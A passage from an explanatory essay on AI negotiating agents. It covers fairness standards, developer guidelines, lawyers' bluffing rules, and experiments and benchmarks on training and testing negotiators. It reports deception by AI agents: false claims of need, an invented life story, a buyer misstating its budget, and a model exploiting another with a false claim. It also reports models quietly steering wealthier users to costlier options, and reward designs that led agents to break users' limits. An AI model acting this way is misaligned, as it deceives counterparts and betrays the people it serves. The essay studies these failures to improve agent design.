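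But the translator may believe that the whole fee is 400, which would make 200 an equal share. The assistant would then be profiting from a factual error rather than adjusting to a different fairness standard. Courts in many countries can set aside a contract when one side made a basic mistake and the other knew it.

Need is harder to deal with, because more information does not remove it. A translator whose rent is due tomorrow may know all the facts, consider 200 unfair and accept it anyway. A loyal agent would take the deal, while an assistant committed to fair dealing would offer more, at the designer's expense.

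The assistant can often find out which case it faces by stating the total fee and the hours each person worked, then asking what the translator has in mind. It should not guess from the translator's nationality, which is weak evidence about an individual. If the translator now asks for 400, the designer gets 600, which is 200 less than a loyal agent would have won but is all that the designer's own standard would give.

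The user's own standard is therefore a sensible default limit on what the assistant takes. The assistant would take more than 600 only if the translator knew the main facts and still considered a smaller share right, or if the designer had explicitly decided to take more. A defender of the loyal agent could object that this rewards users who have no principles, since an opportunist sets no such limit. But a designer who cites hours when the translator wants 500 and ignores them when the translator would take 200 is also an opportunist, and the assistant should not act this way for a user who has not chosen to.

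### What developers have published

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and conduct the company wants from its models, is closest to fair dealing. Anthropic wants Claude to help the people it works with or for, and society, while "avoiding actions that are unsafe, unethical, or deceptive". It also wants Claude to act like a conscientious professional, who does not harm or deceive third parties on a client's behalf. Claude should treat a third party's instructions as information and need not obey them.

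OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where "their instructions don't explicitly address" a situation. The new version has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes "attending to the circumstances of those affected" and following relevant social and professional norms. The translator is clearly one of those affected.

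It is less clear how much this protects the translator if the designer tells the assistant to show no mercy. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. OpenAI also concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. A translator who would happily accept 200 is one of those cases.

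Both companies also have to protect users from the other party. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) warned that a third party might mislead the assistant, for example with malicious instructions hidden in a website. Mowshowitz reports that the current version lists manipulation by third parties as a separate category of risk. A negotiating assistant therefore has to be considerate towards a counterpart whose messages it cannot fully trust.

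### The lawyers' model

Colliander recounts an October 2026 *Financial Times* report that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how agents should negotiate for people. Two people with knowledge of the talks told the newspaper that the company wanted to understand how lawyers press a client's case while respecting that the outcome should be reasonable. The negotiations it has in mind include haggling over goods, customer service disputes and salary offers. Anthropic is also considering how suspicious an agent should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". The company declined to comment.

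The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most US states have adopted in some form, set out what a lawyer owes a client and the other side. The client decides whether to settle. The lawyer pursues the client's goals and generally has no duty to volunteer facts that would help the other side. But the lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact to anyone, and a misleading half-truth can count as one.

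The official commentary allows some bluffing because, by convention, negotiators do not ordinarily treat an estimate of value, or a claim about what a party would accept, as a statement of material fact. The next table applies these rules to the brochure.

| What the designer's side tells the translator | The truth | Lawyers' rule |
|---|---|---|
| The designer will not take less than 550 | The designer would take 450 | Usually a permitted bluff |
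| The translation is worth 350 at most | The designer privately puts it higher | Usually a permitted opinion |
| Another translator has offered to do it for 350 | Nobody has | Forbidden |
| The designer recorded 30 hours in the project file | Ten of them were for another client | Forbidden if it misleads the translator about the work |
| Nothing about the going rate for translation | The rate is higher than the translator thinks | Usually permitted |

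This convention works among lawyers because both sides expect bluffs and discount them. A translator who has never dealt with an AI negotiator may take its "final offer" literally. Anthropic holds Claude to a stricter rule. Claude should basically never lie to anyone it deals with, and a false limit is a lie even if lawyers tolerate it.

An honest assistant can still decline to discuss the designer's limit. The careful agent in *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* protected its user without disclosing one. Zhu and colleagues found that models gained very little by lying, so users would probably lose little from a ban on stating false limits. The ban could even help them, because translators who know that the assistant never misstates a limit have more reason to believe a real one.

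Lies can also expose the user to blame. In August 2026 a US appeals court considered a shopping agent that Perplexity's customers used on Amazon. As Manchon reports, the court reasoned that the agent acts only when its user tells it to, so the user is the one who accesses Amazon's computers. The case concerned website access, but a court might apply similar reasoning to a designer whose assistant invents a rival offer.

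The assistant should also say at the start that it is an AI acting for the designer. Disclosure may put the designer at a slight disadvantage, but the assistant's identity is a basic fact of the negotiation and affects what the translator reveals and how they interpret the replies. Hiding it to get a better offer would mean profiting from the translator's false belief.

### Arguing from a standard the user does not hold

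Suppose the designer believes in shares by contribution, but the assistant thinks equal gains would be easier to defend. The assistant may explain that splitting the surplus equally gives the translator 450, because that is true whatever the designer believes, but it must not claim that the designer is committed to equal gains or that 550 is the neutral answer.

The assistant can also argue from the translator's standard. If the translator believes in equal shares, asking them to pay half of the printing bill only tests whether they apply that rule consistently, so the designer does not have to believe in the rule.

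Lawyers argue positions they do not personally hold, and Anthropic's constitution does not count arguing a side at a user's request as lying. But a user who requests an argument knows that the assistant is arguing a side. The translator made no such request, so the assistant must make clear that it is speaking for the designer. If the translator asks whether the designer really believes in equal gains, the assistant should answer truthfully or decline to answer.

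Changing arguments is more troublesome. An assistant could cite hours in one message, custom in the next and market price in the third, all truthfully. But if it presents each as a matter of principle, the translator will wrongly conclude that the designer is following a principle. The assistant should therefore present such arguments as reasons to accept a figure, and use the word "fair" only for a standard that the designer would also apply with the roles reversed.

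Whether an appeal to need is deceptive depends on what the listener understands. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold used belongings for 69 of the company's staff. One participant asked his agent to talk like a cowboy down on his luck. The agent had up to 100 dollars to spend, but it pleaded "I ain't got much" and got the price of a folding bicycle down from 75 dollars to 65. Few people would take the cowboy literally, but the same plea in an ordinary voice would be a false claim of need. An assistant can also make false claims when nobody has told it to lie. Another agent, arranging a day out with a dog, invented a story about moving into a new home, and Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a person chatting online.

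### How loyalty can fail without the user noticing

Project Deal also tested whether people notice when an assistant serves them badly. Claude interviewed each participant about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then traded without further instructions. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, each participant's agent was equally likely to be Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller one.

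For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was only $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Yet participants gave the two models' deals almost identical fairness ratings, 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant balanced. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's trades and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that chance could easily produce.

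The participants were colleagues trading small items with their employer's money, so they may have cared less about a few dollars than people in an ordinary market would. But the survey showed them the results of all four markets, whereas an ordinary user, such as a designer who gets 500, never learns that another model would have got 550.

An assistant can fail its user by bargaining poorly, or by acting on something it knows about the user in a way the user never requested. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) studied the second failure in 13 models that recommended flights, health insurance and doctoral programmes. The 32 fictional users, half wealthy and half in financial trouble, made identical requests and had the same options at the same prices. The models could look up a user's profile or read their email.

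Eight of the 13 models consistently recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gap, 198 dollars on flights. Some of this may be good service, since a wealthy traveller might well prefer a direct flight, but the gap persisted when users asked for the cheapest flight. In that case, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights that cost an average of 336 dollars to wealthy users and 128 dollars to poor ones, while the gap for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 was about 20 dollars. The models rarely mentioned that a cheaper flight was available.

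Hiding the user's finances from the models largely removed the gap, but hiding other details did not. With employment information hidden, the insurance gap for GPT-5.5 grew by 40 percent. GPT-5-nano looked up users' finances but made little use of them, so access to private information doesn't necessarily lead to steering.

No one in this study haggled with a seller, but a negotiating assistant may read the same email. If it decides that the designer is well off, it might concede more readily to the translator. It would then be applying a standard of need that the designer never chose, and the designer wouldn't see this because the deal would look reasonable.

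### What the user should settle beforehand

Anthropic has explored having users sign a document that sets out the agent's task and rules, according to Colliander, who compares it to a power of attorney. Such a mandate should contain figures wherever possible. In the study by Priyanshu and colleagues, asking for the cheapest option left a gap between rich and poor users, but a numerical price limit nearly closed it for most of the capable models. In Project Deal, telling agents to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices. Aggressive sellers got about 6 dollars more per item, but almost all of this came from the higher asking prices they had named in their interviews. Other experiments found that an agent's tone and patience matter more, so a user should not rely on figures alone.

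The designer should first set a floor, which can be higher than the outside option of 200 if the designer would rather lose the deal than accept 250. A floor of 450 would let the assistant settle under any of the three standards in the running example.

The designer should also say which standard they believe in and which others they could accept. The assistant then knows what to aim for, what it may concede without asking, and when it would be taking more than the designer considers fair. It should point out any weakness in the designer's view, because people tend to favour whichever standard benefits them most.

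The relationship with the translator may be worth money too. If the designer expects three more jobs and would earn 50 more on each with this translator than with a replacement, keeping the translator is worth 150. Conceding 100 now makes sense if the translator would otherwise leave, but not if the translator would demand the same concession on every job.

Finally, the designer has to decide how much risk of losing the deal to accept. A designer with rent to pay might tell the assistant never to refuse an offer above the floor. That instruction rules out using a lottery to discourage inflated claims.

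A quick chat may not be enough to learn all this. After five minutes with their users in Project Swap, agents ranked pairs of books the way their users did 61 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Anthropic considers this good for such a short chat, but found that the market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about the people they represented. The assistant would probably learn more by asking about concrete choices than by asking general questions. It could ask whether the designer would rather take 500 from someone who sincerely believes in equal shares or walk away. Project Swap suggests that agents may need to be certified, as human brokers are, and tested on whether they have understood their client.

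### When to come back and how to explain a concession

The agents in Project Deal never consulted anyone after the interview, and one participant ended up with a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic does not think agents should work this way in the real world. But an assistant that asks about every offer saves its user little effort.

The mandate should decide most cases in advance. The assistant should consult the designer when a deal would cross the floor, when the mandate doesn't cover a term such as the order of names, or when new facts change the size of the surplus. It should also ask before taking much more than the designer's own standard would give. OpenAI's new Model Spec supports this approach. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI tells the model not to treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made".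 The assistant may be confident that the designer would accept 500, but without a mandate it still has to ask.

The designer must approve any such lottery before bargaining starts, because accepting will be tempting once the translator has made a final demand for 500.

Afterwards, the assistant should report how much it conceded and what evidence justified the concession. It might report that the designer received 500 rather than 600, that the translator had twice refused 400, and that the translator's agreement to pay half of the printing bill suggested a sincere belief in equal shares. It should list the offers it rejected and say whether it used private information about the designer.

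A model's stated reasons, however fluent, are weak evidence of how it reached a figure. Manchon points out that people who shop through an agent see a short list and a sentence of explanation, but not the products it dropped. The designer therefore needs the full record of offers and messages, which would show, for example, whether the assistant conceded 100 before the translator had asked for anything.

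## Training an agent to recognise and adjust to other standards

A developer could instruct an assistant to work out the translator's standard and concede only if that standard is sincere, but instructions may not be enough. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, prompted a small model to cooperate with cooperative players and retaliate against greedy ones. The prompts worked in a repeated prisoner's dilemma but not reliably in two games about dividing items. A developer could instead train the model by reinforcement learning, in which case what it learns depends on its practice partners and on what the reward counts.

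### Practising with copies or with one opponent

In *self-play*, copies of a program play each other, which took programs far beyond human ability at Go and chess. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) notes that self-play can in theory find the best strategy in some games where one player's gain is the other's loss. In negotiation, however, both sides lose if they fail to agree. Two copies that always divide a fee by hours worked would agree every time and never learn that other people divide it differently.

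Different models also settle on different conventions. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), strategies that models wrote as code did worse with independently written partners than with copies of themselves. In one game, a Gemini agent recognised that any convention would be arbitrary but picked one and described it as natural, while its GPT partner described the opposite convention that way.

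Self-play can also make a model greedy. When Piche and colleagues trained several open models this way, with each copy maximising its own payoff, it happened to all of them. In one game, the players honestly told each other who valued the coins more, then each tried to take them all.

An agent that practises with one fixed opponent learns that opponent's weaknesses. Piche and colleagues trained a small model against a frozen copy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B in the coin game, where a rock-paper-scissors hand determines who values the coins more. The small model learned to claim the coins by saying that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted. *Prosocial or Selfish?* (2018) found that agents negotiating contracts did poorly with partners they had not met in training. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) tested a freight negotiator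 that had practised only in isolated negotiations. The negotiator found a customer 62 percent of the time in a balanced market, but only 16 percent when customers were scarce and it had to compete with other agents.

### Imitation followed by reinforcement learning

Bergemann and colleagues, who ran the price tournament among leading models, also trained two small open models in two stages. The models were versions of Qwen3 with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters.

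The first was *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate examples. The researchers had another model, DeepSeek-R1, negotiate with itself, then split each negotiation into one exercise per turn. In each exercise, Qwen3 had to produce the next move from the conversation so far. They removed DeepSeek's private reasoning from the earlier turns so that Qwen3 would rely only on what a negotiator can see.

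For the second stage, the researchers trained Qwen3 with *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. Qwen3 negotiated each scenario eight times against GPT-4.1. GRPO then made the choices in attempts with rewards above the average for those eight more likely, and the choices in attempts below it less likely. Comparing attempts at the same scenario prevents an easy scenario from making poor bargaining look good. The researchers kept GPT-4.1 fixed because two models that learn together can develop strange habits.

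In tests, each version of Qwen3 negotiated against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, which it had not faced in training. The surplus share counts only negotiations that ended in a deal.

| | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B seller's deal rate against GPT-4.1 | 97% | 49% | 99% |
| 14B seller's deal rate against o3-mini | 95% | 41% | 96% |
| 8B buyer's surplus share against GPT-4.1 | 22% | 41% | 20% |
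| 8B buyer's surplus share against o3-mini | 11% | 36% | 12% |

Imitation roughly doubled the surplus share in most conditions but usually lowered the deal rate. Reinforcement learning then reversed both changes, leaving most measures within two percentage points of where they started. The main exception was the 8B buyer, which was so weak before training that imitation raised its deal rate as well as its surplus share.

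After imitation, the 14B seller's larger share of each deal did not make up for losing half its deals against GPT-4.1. Before training, it earned about 38 percent of all the surplus available, counting failed negotiations as zero. After imitation, even if it had earned 68 percent of the surplus in every deal it closed, the highest share in any price bracket, it would have earned only 34 percent overall.

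But some of what the 8B buyer learned by imitation carried over to a new opponent, o3-mini. On the cheapest items, the buyer's share rose from 1.8 to 31.5 percent. Bergemann and colleagues conclude that it had learned to scale its offers to an item's value rather than memorise prices.

### Why the reward favoured closing deals

The reward in the second stage was

R = 0.5 × format + 0.5 × execution + 0.5 × consistency + surplus share.

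Each part runs from 0 to 1. The first two measure whether the model issues valid commands that work. Consistency means not accepting or proposing terms worse than ones already rejected.

Suppose the model is selling the bicycle and should accept no less than 60, while the buyer will pay up to 100. If the model does everything else correctly, selling at 70 earns a reward of 1.75, because the seller gets a quarter of the surplus. Walking away earns 1.5, but so does selling at 50, because the reward counts a loss as a surplus share of zero. The model therefore never earns less by closing a deal than by walking away, and it may earn more.

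Bergemann and colleagues blame this feature for the results. When no price could benefit both sides, the 8B seller still made a deal with o3-mini 4 percent of the time before training, 0.25 percent after imitation and 6.5 percent after reinforcement learning. The 14B seller's rate never exceeded 0.25 percent. The researchers propose an explicit penalty for breaking the user's limit, teaching the model to respect limits before teaching it to capture surplus, and training against varied opponents, possibly including earlier versions of the same model.

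*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* describes a 30-billion-parameter buyer that was penalised in training for offers over its budget. Each one ended the negotiation with a reward of −1, and their rate fell from 10 percent to 0.1 percent. The buyer took 84 percent of the surplus in completed deals, compared with 44 percent for GPT-5.4, and closed about as many deals as GPT-5.4 did.

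However, this reward did not include honesty or fairness. In one negotiation, the trained buyer had a budget of 56 dollars but told the seller it could "go no higher" than 30. It also took 70 percent of the surplus from sellers who pleaded desperately for a better price. Ignoring such pleas protects the user from manipulation, but this training does not reward the model for finding out whether the seller's need is real.

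### Building one fairness standard into the agent

*A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies* (Shea and Yu, 2024) puts fairness into both the reward and the search for offers. Its framework, FDHC, aims for the egalitarian outcome, which means equal gains when the parties are dividing money. In the test case, FDHC acted as the seller of a used car. The seller would take no less than 12,500 dollars and the buyer would pay no more than 13,500, so FDHC aimed for 13,000.

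FDHC is not given the buyer's limit, so it estimates the surplus and updates the estimate after each offer. At each turn, GPT-3.5 generates five offers that a person might plausibly make. The program then searches through possible replies, and a neural network trained by self-play estimates how good each resulting position is. These estimates are based on a reward that is roughly the smaller of the two gains, made negative if the seller gets less than the egalitarian share. A price of 13,200 scores about 300 and a price of 12,800 about −300, so the reward pushes FDHC to err in its own favour.

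When FDHC sold to GPT-4 in 100 simulated sales, the two sides' gains differed by an average of 12 percent of the surplus, compared with 57 percent when GPT-4 was the seller. With 30 human buyers, the difference was 30 percent for FDHC and 61 percent for GPT-4. The fairness target also helped the seller, because people paid FDHC an average of 13,032 dollars, compared with 12,702 for GPT-4.

Shea and Yu dropped conversations from the human results when a person walked away from a profitable deal, reasoning that the person was irrational or had misunderstood. All of these conversations were with GPT-4. But these people may have thought the price unfair, as many ultimatum game responders do, and an assistant has to learn to negotiate with people like them.

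Shea and Yu acknowledge that a counterpart could exploit FDHC. On its last turn, FDHC will sell for 100 dollars above its limit, so a buyer who knew this could wait and take 90 percent of the surplus. It also uses only one fairness standard, so for the brochure it would aim for 550 to 450 whatever the translator believed was fair. A developer could set a different target, but would have to choose it before the assistant met the translator.

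### Changing the reward or changing the partner

Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) compared giving an agent a fairness reward with changing its practice partner in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*. Their agents divided books, hats and balls worth up to 10 points to each side. In the usual method, an agent practises with a model that imitates human negotiators. About 80 percent of the human conversations the model learned from had ended in a deal, so it agreed to almost anything, and the agent never learned to compromise.

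The fairness reward was the agent's own points minus 0.75 times the difference between the two sides' points. An 8–2 division in the agent's favour earned 3.5, and a 5–5 division earned 5. The researchers tested six agents, each with about 100 people. Three of them show the main results.

| Agent's reward | Practice partner | Agent's points | Person's points | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | Imitator | 5.6 | 4.7 | 20% |
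| Own points | Selfish agent | 5.9 | 6.2 | 10% |
| Own points minus inequality | Imitator | 6.0 | 5.7 | 5% |

The differences in the agents' own points could be due to chance, but their partners did better in the second and third rows. An agent that practised with a stubborn partner learned to give way when holding out would leave both with nothing, even though its reward did not depend on the other side's points. Agents with the fairness reward lost fewer deals too, but selfish agents tended to exploit them. Chawla and colleagues also tried to train an agent with a mixture of partners, but the training was unstable, perhaps because the conversations were too short for the agent to learn what its partner was like.

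In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) succeeded in training small neural networks against a mixture of players in a simpler setting, a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. The networks played half of their games against another learner and half against simple players, each of which reacted to the previous round in its own fixed way. The networks had to infer from the moves what kind of player they faced, and they learned to cooperate with each other. When the researchers revealed the other player's identity or removed the simple players, the networks learned to defect.

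Adapting to partners also made the networks exploitable. Weis and colleagues froze a network that had learned to adapt and trained a new one against it. The new network learned to extort an unfair share. When two of these extorting networks then trained together, they became more cooperative.

Piche and colleagues found a way to make language models cooperative but harder to exploit. When they rewarded agents for both players' total payoff, those agents averaged 17.5 points against greedy agents, which got 50.6. They then used *Advantage Alignment*, which encourages an agent to help the other player when the game has been going well for the agent itself, and to do the opposite when it has been going badly. The resulting agents averaged 26 against greedy agents, which got 30, and about 42 with each other. A new model trained to beat them learned to cooperate instead.

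Practising against earlier versions of itself helped the model in one game, but every run without Advantage Alignment still ended in greed, as did two of the eight runs with it. An assistant trained to reciprocate in this way could also misread a sincere demand for equal shares as greed and retaliate.

*ConventionPlay* (2026) comes closer to training a norm-adaptive policy. Its agent practised with some partners that always followed one convention and others that could follow several. It learned to keep signalling the more valuable convention if its partner seemed able to adapt, and otherwise to follow the partner's convention. It did as well as agents trained by other methods when paired with rigid partners, and better with flexible ones. But the experiment scored pairs by their joint reward, so partners had no reason to fake rigidity, as an opportunistic negotiator would.

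### A proposed training design

These results suggest a way to train the designer's assistant. The proposal below combines parts that researchers have tested separately, but they have not tested the whole design.

Some practice partners would sincerely hold one standard, such as equal shares, equal gains, or shares by contribution, need or custom. Partners with the same standard would differ in their outside options and in how much money they would give up for fairness. Other partners would be opportunists, and some of these would keep learning during training so that they would find any claim the assistant rewards.

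Language models could play most of these partners. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) describes a version that needs few resources, in which a model practises with a frozen copy of itself that has an opposing persona. The copy may not keep to its persona under pressure, though. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) uses prompts to give models particular preferences, then estimates the models' inequality aversion from their choices. A developer could use a similar check to discard partners that do not act on their assigned standard.

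Some of the agent's training partners should be people. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) reports that pairs of models and pairs of people both settled on shared ways of describing things, but mixed pairs did not.

Training would start with imitation, which taught Qwen3 to scale its offers. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found that a model fine-tuned on bargaining dialogues that people preferred also did well in unfamiliar markets and against an unfamiliar seller. During reinforcement learning, the assistant would never see a partner's label, but it should get the same kinds of information as in real use. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues trained another negotiator among rivals, but some of its inputs took different values in testing than in training. As a shipper, it earned less than all eight competitors in two of three market conditions.

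Each practice episode would cover two brochures, with the hours and outside options swapped for the second. If an episode covered only one brochure, accepting 500 would always earn the assistant more than refusing, even if the translator were an opportunist, so training would teach it to give in.

The reward for an episode would be

R = G − V − F − 0.1B.

- G is the user's total gain as a fraction of the total surplus. It counts the user's income only up to what the user's own standard would give over both jobs, unless the user has authorised more.
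- V is the number of deals that break the user's mandate.
- F is the number of false statements.
- B measures errors in identifying the partner's standard. Before each offer, the assistant gives a probability for each type of partner. B is the average over these forecasts of the sum of squared errors, which is 0 for a certain, correct answer and 2 for a certain, wrong one.

### What the reward would favour

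The designer thinks shares should match contribution, which would give the designer 600 on the first brochure and 400 on the second, so the designer's income counts only up to 1,000. The outside options total 300 and the surplus totals 1,400. The table assumes that the mandate allows all of these deals and that an opportunist will take 500 rather than lose a job.

| What the assistant does | Translator | Designer's income | G |
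|---|---|---|---|
| Insists on hours both times | Sincere equal-sharer | 200 + 400 | 0.21 |
| Accepts equal shares for both jobs | Sincere equal-sharer | 500 + 500 | 0.50 |
| Gives in to each new demand | Opportunist | 500 + 400 | 0.43 |
| Accepts equal shares, then holds the translator to them | Opportunist | 500 + 500 | 0.50 |
| Argues from hours, then from equal shares | Accepts any argument | 600 + 500 | 0.50 |

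The reward favours an assistant that adjusts to a different standard and then expects the translator to keep to it. In the last row, the assistant itself behaves like an opportunist, but the extra 100 adds nothing to its reward because income above 1,000 does not count.

A deal that breaks the mandate is always worse than walking away, since the penalty is 1 and G cannot exceed 0.5. For the same reason, lying has no net benefit on average if the training software catches at least half of all false statements. The software can check many claims directly, because it has access to the true hours, outside options and mandate.

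The last term penalises false confidence. After the translator's first demand for 500, the expected B is 0.58 if the assistant honestly reports the earlier estimates, which put 57 percent on a sincere equal-sharer, and 0.86 if it claims to be certain of equal shares. The weight on B is small so that the assistant does not sacrifice good deals to learn more about its partner.

### What could go wrong

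The assistant might still learn to always concede in single jobs, because a refusal helps only in later negotiations. Some training should therefore use single jobs but average the reward over many partners who can see the assistant's record, so that always conceding would lower the average.

The agent might also give away more than the user allowed. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) argues that training alone cannot reliably make agents follow norms, so software should enforce limits during the negotiation. That would work for a floor of 450, which is easy to check, but it would not show whether a concession above the floor was wise.

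The assistant could learn caricatures of cultures from synthetic partners. If a developer wrote a persona for an Egyptian negotiator who refuses generous offers, the assistant might learn to expect refusals from anyone with an Egyptian name, although most of the students in Cairo were willing to accept such offers. To avoid this, the developer could assign standards to synthetic partners independently of their names, languages and nationalities. The assistant would lose little accuracy, since group membership is weak evidence of a person's standard. It would still need real conversations from many countries to learn local customs. Chawla and colleagues tested their agents only with Americans who were native English speakers, and caution that the results may not hold elsewhere.

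The assistant could also learn to argue for whichever standard favours its user. Swapping the roles and capping the income that counts remove most of the incentive to do this, and the penalty for false statements applies to claims about what the designer believes. But the incentive returns if the designer authorises the assistant to take more than the designer's own standard would give, because the assistant can switch arguments without saying anything false.

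A penalty for misleading the other side might close this gap. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured deception by how far a conversation moved a listener's beliefs away from the truth. This matched human judgements better than counting false statements did, and it need not penalise an assistant for keeping its user's limit private. Training a model to reduce this measure cut deception by 78 percent compared with a standard version of the model, but the task score was 0.40 rather than 0.53. The task was to persuade a buyer to view a house, so the beliefs concerned the house's features. A developer would have to adapt the measure to track the translator's beliefs about the designer's principles.

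## Testing whether an agent handles other standards well

Suppose two assistants each negotiate for the designer with two translators. Both translators demand equal shares, but one sincerely believes in them and the other is an opportunist. The first assistant agrees to 500 each with the sincere translator, but the opportunist walks away. The second agrees to 500 each with the opportunist but fails to reach a deal with the sincere translator. Both assistants close one deal out of two and win the designer the same amount, but only the first judged its counterparts correctly.

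Most negotiation tests report deal rates and surplus shares, but those measures alone cannot distinguish these two assistants. A tester also has to know what kind of counterpart the assistant faced.

### What recent tests measure

*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) had 13 language models haggle over prices with a simulated counterpart. The models had to infer the counterpart's reservation price, urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive), all of which the researchers knew. A formula with some randomness chose the counterpart's prices, and GPT-5.2 only put those decisions into words. Every model faced the same 1,800 negotiations, so differences in results came from the models, not their opponents.

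Twelve of the 13 models closed at least 95 percent of the possible deals. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed nearly all of them but took only 52 percent of the surplus, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 closed slightly fewer deals but took 69 percent. The models also reported their beliefs about the counterpart, and Grok 4.20's were the most accurate, but it came ninth in surplus.

To find out why a model fell short of the best strategy against this simulator, the researchers first gave it the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to each type of counterpart, then told it the actual type. Any improvement from the first step shows how much of the gap came from poor inference. Further improvement from the second shows how much came from uncertainty that even an ideal observer would have, and the remaining gap comes from poor decisions. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the correct probabilities closed only 1 percent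 of the gap, but revealing the type closed all of it. For GPT-4o-mini, 98 percent of the gap remained after the type was revealed. The same procedure could show whether an assistant overpaid a translator because it misread them or because it read them correctly and bargained badly.

All 13 models took a smaller share when the counterpart's messages revealed its stance than when they were less revealing. Friendly messages led models to concede too much. A test of fairness standards should therefore have counterparts state each standard in several tones. Otherwise, a model may seem to respect a standard when it is only responding to a friendly tone.

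Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, studied how agents use knowledge of the other side. Two copies of the model Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, such as price, colour and warranty. Giving the seller a ranked list of the buyer's priorities helped the buyer. On a scale where 0 is as bad as walking away and 1 is ideal, the buyer's average result rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044.

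The informed agents' private reasoning usually identified the other side's priorities correctly, so the researchers looked for the mistake in the offers. They scored each change of offer in two ways:

- Concession to the counterpart: c = Σ max(0, d × Δ). For each term, Δ is the change in the agent's offer, and d is +1 or −1 depending on which direction the agent believes the counterpart wants.
- Own gain: g = the average of s × Δ over the terms that matter most to the agent, where s is +1 or −1 depending on which direction the agent itself wants.

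A good trade makes both scores positive, such as when the assistant gives the translator 50 more and gets first credit in return. When agents made concessions in the car negotiations, g was typically near zero or negative. Requiring agents to state what they would give and what they wanted back did not fix this, and among informed pairs it raised the share of failed negotiations from 13 to 20 percent.

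A test can also include tasks where the deal that looks fair is wasteful. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, two agents divide 100 units each of two goods. The first agent values each unit of good A at 2 and each unit of good B at 1, and the second agent values them the other way round. Splitting both goods equally produces a total value of 300, but giving each agent all of its preferred good produces 400. The same paper tested two small Llama models in an auction where bidding one's true value is the best strategy. The winning bid matched the bidder's true value in all 30 of one model's auctions, but in only one of the other's. A tester who checked only who got the item would have missed this difference, because with both models it always went to the bidder who valued it most.

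None of these three tests gives counterparts different fairness standards. TERMS-Bench comes closest, because a developer could replace its three stances with three standards and keep the rest of the method.

### A proposed cross-play test

A cross-play table could fill the gap. The design below is a proposal, not an existing benchmark.

Each row of the table is a set of instructions for the assistant, such as to insist on the user's standard, accept any standard the counterpart asserts, or check a claim before conceding. In three columns, the counterpart is a translator who sincerely believes in equal shares, equal gains or shares by contribution. In another three, an opportunist asserts each of these standards in turn. In the last column, the baseline, the opportunist says nothing about fairness.

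Ordinary software should decide which offers each simulated counterpart accepts, and a language model should only write the counterpart's messages. Otherwise, a persuasive assistant might talk an egalitarian counterpart out of its standard.

Tests should also keep offers separate from conversation. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* describes rereading three negotiations that software had marked as failures and finding that two were agreements in wording the software did not recognise. Bergemann and colleagues avoided this problem by having agents make and accept offers through formal commands and send messages through a separate channel.

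In the formulas below, u is the user's gain over the outside option, v is the counterpart's gain and S is the surplus.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Negotiations in which the assistant rates the true type most likely ÷ all negotiations |
| Deal rate | Deals ÷ negotiations in which an acceptable deal existed |
| Gain over baseline | Average u for this assistant − average u for one that always insists on the user's standard |
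| Surplus lost | 1 − (average u + average v) ÷ S |
| Exploitability | Highest average v the opportunist gets by asserting any standard − average v when it asserts nothing |
| Obedience | Negotiations with no breach of the user's mandate ÷ all negotiations |
| False statements | False statements by the assistant ÷ all negotiations |

The tester should calculate the deal rate separately for each column, because failing to reach a deal with a sincere translator is a different failure from failing to reach one with an opportunist. A deal is acceptable if it satisfies both the user's mandate and the counterpart's minimum. Some negotiations should have no acceptable deal, so that the assistant has to walk away to obey its user.

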